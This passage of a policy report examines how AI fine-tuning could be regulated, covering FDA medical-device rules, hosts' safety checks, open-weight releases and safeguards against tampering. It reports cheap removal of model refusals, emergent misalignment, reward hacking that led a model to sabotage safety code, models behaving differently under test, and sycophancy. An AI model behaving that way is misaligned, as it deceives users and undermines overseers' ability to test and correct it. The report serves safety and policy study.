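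The FDA treats software more strictly than hardware. It says traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure, so it does not recommend applying its parts flowchart to software. It lists software tasks that are probably not remanufacturing, including installing the manufacturer's updates, reinstalling the original program, scanning for viruses and managing user accounts. It regards most other software changes as likely remanufacturing, though a company can document why a particular change is not significant. An outside company that retrained a scanner's AI model would almost certainly be remanufacturing the scanner.

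A company that remanufactures a device takes on most of the duties of a manufacturer. It must generally:

- register with the FDA every year and list the device
- run a quality system covering design, purchasing and production
- report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions
- report recalls and corrections that it makes to reduce a health risk
- update the label, warnings and instructions
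- obtain any marketing authorisation the changed device needs before doing the work

The last duty depends on the device's risk class. Most devices in the lowest class need no authorisation. Those in the middle class usually need a 510(k) clearance, for which the company must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The highest class needs premarket approval, based on scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. The final guidance added that the FDA can also inspect remanufacturers (Craven, 2024, *FDA issues long-awaited device remanufacturing guidance*).

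The FDA can leave repairers uncertified partly because a repair has a clear target, the device's original specification. A hospital can test whether a repaired pump delivers the right dose without knowing the technician's qualifications. Fine-tuning usually has no such target, because its purpose is to make the model behave differently. Most fine-tuning is therefore closer to remanufacturing than to repair, so leaving repairers uncertified is a poor precedent for it.

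### Changes approved in advance

Requiring a new submission for every significant change is awkward for AI, because developers improve models by retraining them repeatedly. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A manufacturer describes future changes in the plan when it applies for authorisation of a device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

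The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025 as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same three parts:

- **The changes.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, and states whether people or software will make them, how often, and whether every device will receive the same version.
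- **The method.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The tests need pass limits that the manufacturer sets beforehand.
- **The effects.** The manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including the risk that the model will work less well for some groups of patients.

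Manufacturers can submit a plan when they seek authorisation through a 510(k), premarket approval or De Novo (a route for new kinds of device that are not in the highest risk class). A hospital cannot use the manufacturer's plan to retrain the model independently. An outside company could presumably apply as a remanufacturer, with its own authorisation and plan.

A plan may cover changes that improve accuracy through retraining, let the device use images from new makes of scanner, or improve performance for a particular group of patients. It may not change the device's intended use. Significant changes outside the plan, and changes to the plan itself, generally need a new submission. The 2025 version of the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a manufacturer must apply again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If a manufacturer departs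 from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

### Retraining a model for a new scanner

Suppose a company sells a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The FDA has authorised it for two makes of X-ray machine, with a plan that allows the company to add others. A third make produces images with slightly different contrast, and the model misses too many collapsed lungs in them. The company collects images from machines of the third make and retrains the model.

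It then tests the new version on images it has kept from the training team. Most of these images come from hospitals that supplied no training data. The plan sets limits for the new machine and for the two old ones, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Limit in the plan | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
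| Collapsed lungs detected, new machine | Lower bound of at least 88% | 368 of 400 (92%), lower bound 89.3% | Pass |
| Normal images correctly cleared, new machine | Lower bound of at least 85% | 712 of 800 (89%), lower bound 86.8% | Pass |
| Collapsed lungs detected, old machines | No more than 2 points below the original version | 90%, down from 94% | Fail |

The lower bound allows for luck in the choice of test images. If the model is right in a share p of n images, the bound is approximately

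p − 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the first test, p is 0.92 and n is 400, which gives 0.893.

The company must record the failure and may not release this version, even though it works well on the new machine. If an investigation shows that something unrelated to the plan caused the failure, such as corrupted test files, the company may run the test again. Otherwise hospitals keep the current version.

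The FDA also expects the company to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. Otherwise, a model that lost two points in each of five updates could pass every time and end up ten points worse.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tests five independently has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing at least one. An inspector can detect this only if the company has kept honest records of its failed tests.

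If the update passes all the tests, the company can release it without waiting for the FDA. The company must update the label where necessary, and the FDA expects it to tell users what has changed and to monitor the model in use. The company would need a new submission to make the model look for tumours as well, or to relax the 88% limit.

### A procedure with a test at the end

The FDA approves the procedure for retraining the model and requires the company to run a quality system, but it does not license the engineers who do the retraining. It must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the company's manufacturing breaks the quality rules. Because an approved procedure can still produce a bad model, every new version must also pass the tests before patients depend on it.

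However, the manufacturer runs those tests itself, and the FDA does not review the results before each release. A company could invent its results, as Bradken's metallurgist did for submarine steel, and release a bad model. An independent laboratory that held the test images could make this much harder. The 2024 guidance explains how the system should work, but it is not evidence that the system works, because it gives no count of authorised plans and no results from devices changed under them.

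This approach would suit the hospital that fine-tunes a small model to turn doctors' notes into medication lists. The hospital could collect a few thousand notes, have pharmacists write the correct lists, and set a maximum error rate before any retraining. The approach is harder to apply to a frontier model that might help someone make a weapon. Doctors can agree on whether a lung has collapsed, and 400 X-rays are a reasonable sample of the cases a hospital will see, but nobody can collect a similar sample of the ways a determined person might ask a frontier model for help.

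## Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers

In hosted fine-tuning, the weights never leave the host's servers, so the host can control who fine-tunes the model. The host can enforce its rules in one place, whereas an aviation regulator has to enforce its rules in thousands of hangars.

### Which models customers can tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, it has refused jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop taking new jobs from its remaining customers. They can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its timetable, so the closure is not evidence that the company considered fine-tuning too dangerous.

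Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models and still lets customers fine-tune some of them. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed seven OpenAI models and four open-weight ones. The list has probably changed since, because Microsoft scheduled the GPT-4.1 base models to retire in October. Fine-tuned models follow a separate timetable.

The strongest model on the list was GPT-5. Microsoft (2026) took GPT-5 tuning out of preview in May but still required approval, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes access as invitation-only. Microsoft does not appear to publish its approval criteria. Even GPT-5 is now an old model, which OpenAI will shut down on its own service on 11 December 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement.

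Google lets customers tune some of its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example. Google may restrict tuning of other models. In *Allowlist request*, a customer asks Google for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did not appear among the customer's tunable models.

Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, lets customers fine-tune Amazon's Nova models and several of Meta's Llama models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. In February, Amazon added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, the model produces answers, a grader chosen by the customer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

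Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, specialises in fine-tuning open-weight models. Its service, Tinker, began as a closed beta running on the company's own computers, according to The Decoder. In July 2026 the company released its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that customers could tune it on Tinker or download the full weights from Hugging Face.

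A customer turned away by Tinker could download Inkling and tune it elsewhere, and could deliberately remove its safeguards. With a closed model, the host's refusal is final unless another host offers the same model. OpenAI's withdrawal therefore makes its closed models harder to modify, but it may lead some customers to use open-weight models, where nobody has to check their work.

A regulator may have a manageable number of customers to deal with. In February 2026, Microsoft announced that existing customers could continue to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and said that "hundreds of customers" had used tuned versions (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). That figure covers only two models at one host, but it is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of altered models on Hugging Face.

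### What the hosts check

Microsoft's checks come closest to a certified procedure. Before training starts, software scans the customer's examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the job fails if the scan finds too much. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks it if harmful answers exceed a fixed limit. Customers cannot change the limits. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes these checks for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the details may differ for newer models.

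OpenAI also tests the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the test covers 13 categories, including harassment, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. Each category has its own limit on failed examples, and OpenAI blocks a model that exceeds any of these limits. It tells the customer which categories the model failed, and advises customers to run their own tests for their particular use.

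The other three hosts publish much less about compulsory safety tests. Google's tuning instructions include an optional evaluation, and the example measures how fluent the answers are. Amazon says customers can use a model immediately after reinforcement fine-tuning, without further deployment steps (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026)). Both companies may run checks that they don't describe in these documents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users from removing safeguards to produce prohibited content and makes them responsible for what they build, but it includes no identity check or test.

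None of the five appears to require proof that the person doing the tuning is competent. Microsoft lets an ordinary user in a customer's organisation train a model, but only someone with an owner's permissions may deploy it. This resembles the difference between a mechanic and an inspector, except that the customer assigns the roles and an owner may do both jobs.

Microsoft also keeps very little evidence, less than the Navy would accept for a submarine valve. After its safety evaluation, it records only whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects the customer's privacy, but if the model later caused harm, an investigator could not use that record to find out how close the model had come to failing the evaluation.

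Strict screening also obstructs legitimate work. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) described an organisation that needed violent examples to train a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the filters on its deployed models, but the training job still failed because of the violent text. A certificate could help if the host accepted it as grounds for an exception.

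Customers also need to know that the test stays the same. In a forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset that had previously produced a passing model produced a failing one with identical settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. A regulator relying on a host's test would need to know which version each model had passed.

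People can evade screening of training data, so *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that investigates the whole fine-tuning job, including the finished model. The agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. If ten of a host's 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would flag about six of them and 100 harmless ones, so about 95% of flagged jobs would be harmless. That is accurate enough for choosing which jobs a person should examine, but not for banning customers automatically. The agent also had difficulty with harmless jobs that slightly damaged a model's safeguards by accident.

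Regulators could require hosts to run such checks. One American bill would treat the launch of a new fine-tuning service as a substantial modification of the model. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will have to cover the risks from later modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make, but they warn that developers facing such rules may restrict modification too much. A developer could avoid having to check customers by not offering fine-tuning at all.

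### Safeguards lost by accident

Researchers have known since 2023 that a customer can damage a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, then gave them 330 harmful requests. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to override many of the safeguards, and it cost about $0.20 on OpenAI's service (Stanford HAI, 2024). The models then helped with kinds of harm that had not appeared in the training data.

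They also fine-tuned the models on popular public datasets of ordinary instructions, such as requests to summarise a text or suggest a recipe. After training on one of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to over 30% of the harmful requests, compared with around 5% before. For Llama 2 the share rose from almost zero to around 16%. Ordinary examples train the model to do what the user asks and rarely include a request it should refuse, which may be why the models refuse less often afterwards.

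Those models are obsolete, but later work found the same problem and showed that it is hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. Versions trained on the same data with the same settings could receive different safety scores because of the random seed, the number that determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A modifier could therefore follow an approved procedure exactly both times and get one model that passes and one that fails.

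### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned; for example, it said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

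Training on 6,000 examples of secure code did not have this effect, so coding practice alone was not the cause. Training on insecure code did not have it either when the user in the examples had asked for such code to teach a security class. The code was the same, but supplying it no longer betrayed the user. The model that showed the effect had apparently learned something about how an assistant treats people, as well as how to write bad code.

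In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion weights was susceptible. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on doctors' notes, a few mistakes in the notes would probably not cause the effect, since the datasets in the study consisted of bad advice. But a hospital that bought a poor dataset might get a model that was worse in ways it never thought to test.

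Work published in 2026 made the effect look more fundamental. In *Nature* in January, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases, with the newer GPT-4.1 more affected than GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that models learn to be harmful in general more readily than to give bad advice in only one field. Better base models do not seem to have solved the problem, though there is little public evidence about the newest closed models, partly because outsiders cannot fine-tune them.

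The defences are more encouraging. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely realigned it. Anthropic researchers studied a related danger in reinforcement training, where a model may learn to trick the grader instead of doing the task. Their model learned to cheat on programming tests and then tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad. Microsoft warns its customers to watch for this kind of cheating, but mainly as a sign that their grader needs improving.

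A customer can only repair a problem that somebody has noticed, and the hosts' published tests may not detect this one. The tests cover categories of content such as violence and harassment. A calm argument that AI should deceive its owners might not be flagged under any of OpenAI's 13 categories. A certified procedure would need to add questions about honesty, power and the treatment of users.

### A test before and after

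Suppose a travel company wants a model that answers customers' emails in the company's style. A certified procedure could have four steps, illustrated here with invented numbers.

1. The company sends the original model 1,000 prompts that ask for harmful help. A judge, either a person or another model, finds that ten of the answers are harmful (1%).
2. The company fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old emails.
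3. It sends the new model the same prompts, using the same settings and the same judge. This time 30 answers are harmful (3%).
4. It compares the rise with a limit set before training. The company must be reasonably sure that the true rise is below 1.5 percentage points.

Because 1,000 prompts are only a sample, the company calculates a 95% range for the true rise. If p₁ and p₂ are the harmful shares before and after, and n is the number of prompts given to each version, the range is approximately

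(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

The rate of harmful answers rises by 2.0 percentage points, plus or minus 1.2. The upper end of that range is 3.2 points, so the model fails. The company adds examples of good refusals to its training data and fine-tunes the original model again. It then tests both versions on 1,000 fresh prompts. The original gives 10 harmful answers and the new version gives 12. The upper end of the range is now 1.1 points, so the model passes.

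The number of prompts matters a great deal. Suppose fine-tuning really has raised the harmful share from 1% to 3%, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To have a 90% chance of detecting the rise, the tester needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97]/0.02² ≈ 835

prompts for each version. The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. With fewer prompts, the tester will often miss the change.

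| Prompts per version | Approximate chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26% |
| 300 | 54% |
| 835 | 90% |
| 2,000 | More than 99% |

The formula assumes the two sets of answers are independent. Using the same prompts for both usually makes the test somewhat more sensitive, because some prompts are harder than others for both versions.

A regulator should also consider who benefits from a small test. If the rule rejects a model only when the tester finds a clear rise, a company that tests with 100 prompts has about a 75% chance of passing a model that gives three times as many harmful answers as before. The travel company's rule has the opposite effect. With 100 prompts and one harmful answer from each version, the upper end of the range would be about 2.8 points, so the model would fail even though nothing had apparently changed. This gives the company a good reason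 to pay for a larger test.

Ten answers to each of 100 prompts are less informative than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, because the model may treat similar prompts alike. The tester must keep the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, constant, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that it affects the scores. A careless judge can also make the rate of harmful answers appear to rise. If a new judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, a true rate of 1% will appear to be about 3%.

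This procedure suits the travel company, for which a small increase in bad answers is a nuisance or an embarrassment. It is much weaker protection against mass harm. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 333, and someone determined to get help with a weapon can ask more times than that. Models may also behave better during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

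### Trusted access

Testing a model doesn't show what a customer intends to do with it, so AI companies have begun to grant access for some powerful uses based on who the user is. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber for people who do defensive security work, such as finding flaws in software so the owner can fix them. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for their teams. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask about attacks.

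OpenAI appears to decide which cyber models a customer can use based on how far it trusts them. It plans to retire a preview of its GPT-5.5 cyber model on 1 February 2027, and recommends replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you." In April 2026 Anthropic went further, giving its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

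Anthropic said at the time that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws. This is good evidence that approved users can do valuable work with a model that would be dangerous in general release. But outsiders can't judge how well the programmes keep attackers out without knowing how many applicants the companies rejected, how many approved accounts were misused or stolen, and how long the companies took to notice. Neither company appears to have published these figures. Identity checks also favour people with an employer and standard documents over independent researchers, who find many software flaws.

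An identity check is better suited to a host than to a regulator that issues certificates and doesn't monitor the holders afterward. The host can watch what approved customers do and close an account the same day. But it has to keep watching, because an honest employee can lose a password or change jobs.

These programmes mostly give approved people a model that the developer has already adapted, rather than permission to adapt it themselves. Because everyone gets the same version, the developer can test it once and thoroughly. A security company that wants to train a model on its own private code gains less from this, and may have to fine-tune an older or open-weight model instead.

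## Open weights: the release of gpt-oss and what followed

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight language models that anyone may download, change and sell. The larger one has about 117 billion weights but runs on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. The company therefore had to assess before the release what others might turn the models into.

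### The worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) but did not publish the resulting models. Previously, developers of open models had mostly tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model whose refusals anyone can remove.

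They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, which did not damage its general abilities. Then, to improve its skills in biology and hacking, they trained it on specialist biology questions with a web browser and on hacking competition puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

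Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" level of danger in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

| Biology test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
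| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model was strong on written questions but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. On OpenAI's biology tests it scored below o3 on all but one, where it led by a point. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about level on average, although SecureBio's wider assessment put o3 ahead. Matching o3 offered little reassurance, because o3 was close to High. In July 2025 OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

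Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. It had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals didn't help, and many of its failures came from general weaknesses such as stopping too early. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

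OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other models for harm, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

The test had several weaknesses. The training data were limited, the tools were simple, and most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack. An attacker also has more time than a developer with a release date and can use methods invented after the test.

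Wallace and colleagues themselves pointed out a further problem with comparing each release with its rivals. If every new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, a series of acceptable releases can lead to an unacceptable level of danger. The FDA limits similar drift in medical AI by having manufacturers test each update against the original version. The equivalent for open weights would be a fixed limit on danger that no developer may exceed, whatever its competitors have released.

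### What OpenAI asked its reviewers

OpenAI showed a draft of the study to SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, though METR said the approval process had not changed its conclusions.

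METR's most serious complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would classify a model as High. The older o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, correcting errors in published procedures, mattered a great deal. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. The reviewers could therefore help make the test harder but could not check whether OpenAI had applied its own standard. METR had no equivalent of the approved data that an aircraft inspector checks a major repair against before signing it off.

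METR also described a case that the test did not cover. A biology start-up with more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined might heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and publish the improved weights. Anyone could then download a model with more dangerous knowledge than the one OpenAI tested. Certification could help here, because a start-up can be identified and located, and it has a reason to obey the law.

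Few developers have repeated OpenAI's test. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines Lab then ran one on its Inkling models and reported in July, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. However, the company described only training the models to comply, not OpenAI's second step of training them to be better at biology or hacking, so its test was probably less demanding.

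### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If someone found a dangerous flaw, OpenAI could publish a corrected model, but each user would have to choose to install it.

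The licence does not give OpenAI control either. OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence whose permissions are irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. OpenAI therefore could not later limit fine-tuning of the copies already in circulation to certified parties.

A stricter licence would have given OpenAI grounds to sue, but the weights would still have worked for anyone who broke its terms. OpenAI would have had to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them, and even a court order would not have retrieved copies already passed on. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. A government can do more than a copyright owner, such as requiring an export licence before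 publication, but after publication it has the same difficulty finding the copies.

The FAA could ground the jets with Tamarack's winglets because aircraft are registered, but nobody keeps a register of the computers that hold gpt-oss.

### What people gain from open weights

The same lack of control helps many people who modify models honestly. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' notes to another company. It can also keep using a version that works, because no developer can retire a downloaded model. OpenAI noted that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations, and that open models could matter most where money is short or privacy is a concern.

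Fine-tuning also produces safety tools. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against a content policy supplied by the user. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government contest for automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Researchers also learned much of what they know about the weakness of model refusals by studying open weights directly, which a closed service does not allow.

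The think tank ORF Middle East argues that most governments and companies may have to build their cyber defences on open models, because American developers give their strongest hacking models to only a few hundred approved organisations. No one choosing those organisations can predict who will be attacked next. This is a good argument for letting many people modify capable models, though attackers could modify them too.

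Open models can also be cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, priced one long simulated attack at about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The open frontier in late 2026

Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models. In July, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. In November it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the world according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The other leading Chinese developers are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight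 models* (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, but the download figure comes from Hugging Face. American developers of open models include OpenAI, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab.

Moonshot also has a commercial reason to publish its weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Such a developer would therefore lose customers under a rule that discouraged publication.

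Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test.

| Who measured | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models, and Epoch AI is a research group that collects its estimates on its *Open-weight models* page. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for hacking in 2025, so it has probably narrowed. However, Epoch AI's October figure suggests the gap did not keep shrinking.

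Open-weight models have changed a great deal since OpenAI tested gpt-oss. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as step 11. When the American and British agencies later tested Kimi K3, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access. AISI's simulations have no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

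Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argues that these advances make the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. But a delay of about six months is still valuable if defenders use it to fix their software, and AISI treats the delay as time to prepare. A certification scheme limited to closed models would give defenders the same few months.

### Removing refusals, and the harm so far

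Removing a model's refusals is cheap and common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Even when a developer has made this harder, the extra fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to modify the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again.

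Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without expertise. Certifying or policing every individual who might fine-tune a model would therefore not address the main danger, that a single modified copy can spread.

The best-documented harm involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. But in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as proof of safety.

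The clearest evidence from 2026 is still experimental. Software makers often publish a security fix in their source code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, in research that did not target real users. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, but both were closed, so the incident is not evidence about open weights.

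Misuse of open-weight models would probably leave few records even if it were common. A hosting company can search its logs after an attack, but someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no logs with the developer, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive later fine-tuning. One family of methods, tamper-resistant training, rehearses the attack. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for harm, measures how dangerous it has become, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. After many repetitions, the developer hopes to have weights w that minimise

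L(w) + λH(A(w))

where L(w) is the model's loss on ordinary tasks, A(w) is the set of weights after the simulated attack, H measures how harmful that attacked model is, and λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance. The weakness is in A. The developer can rehearse only some attacks, and a real attacker can choose another.

Casper and colleagues found that the best of these defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them, although inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful training examples. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

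A related approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge. It often hides the knowledge instead of removing it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples, according to Tse and colleagues.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. The model never learns the material, so an attacker has nothing to uncover. In a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models lacked much biological-weapons knowledge and were far more resistant to fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A filtered model could still answer a dangerous question when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An attacker can supply such documents by connecting the model to a search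 engine.

OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had roughly halved some of the biological material in the training data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the material may not be enough, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

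In their 2026 reviews, Casper and colleagues (March) and Tse and colleagues (November) both conclude that these methods are not yet sufficient. The methods can raise the cost of an attack, and an increase from a few dollars to a few thousand would stop some people. But no developer can currently promise that a safeguard will withstand modification by someone determined to remove it.

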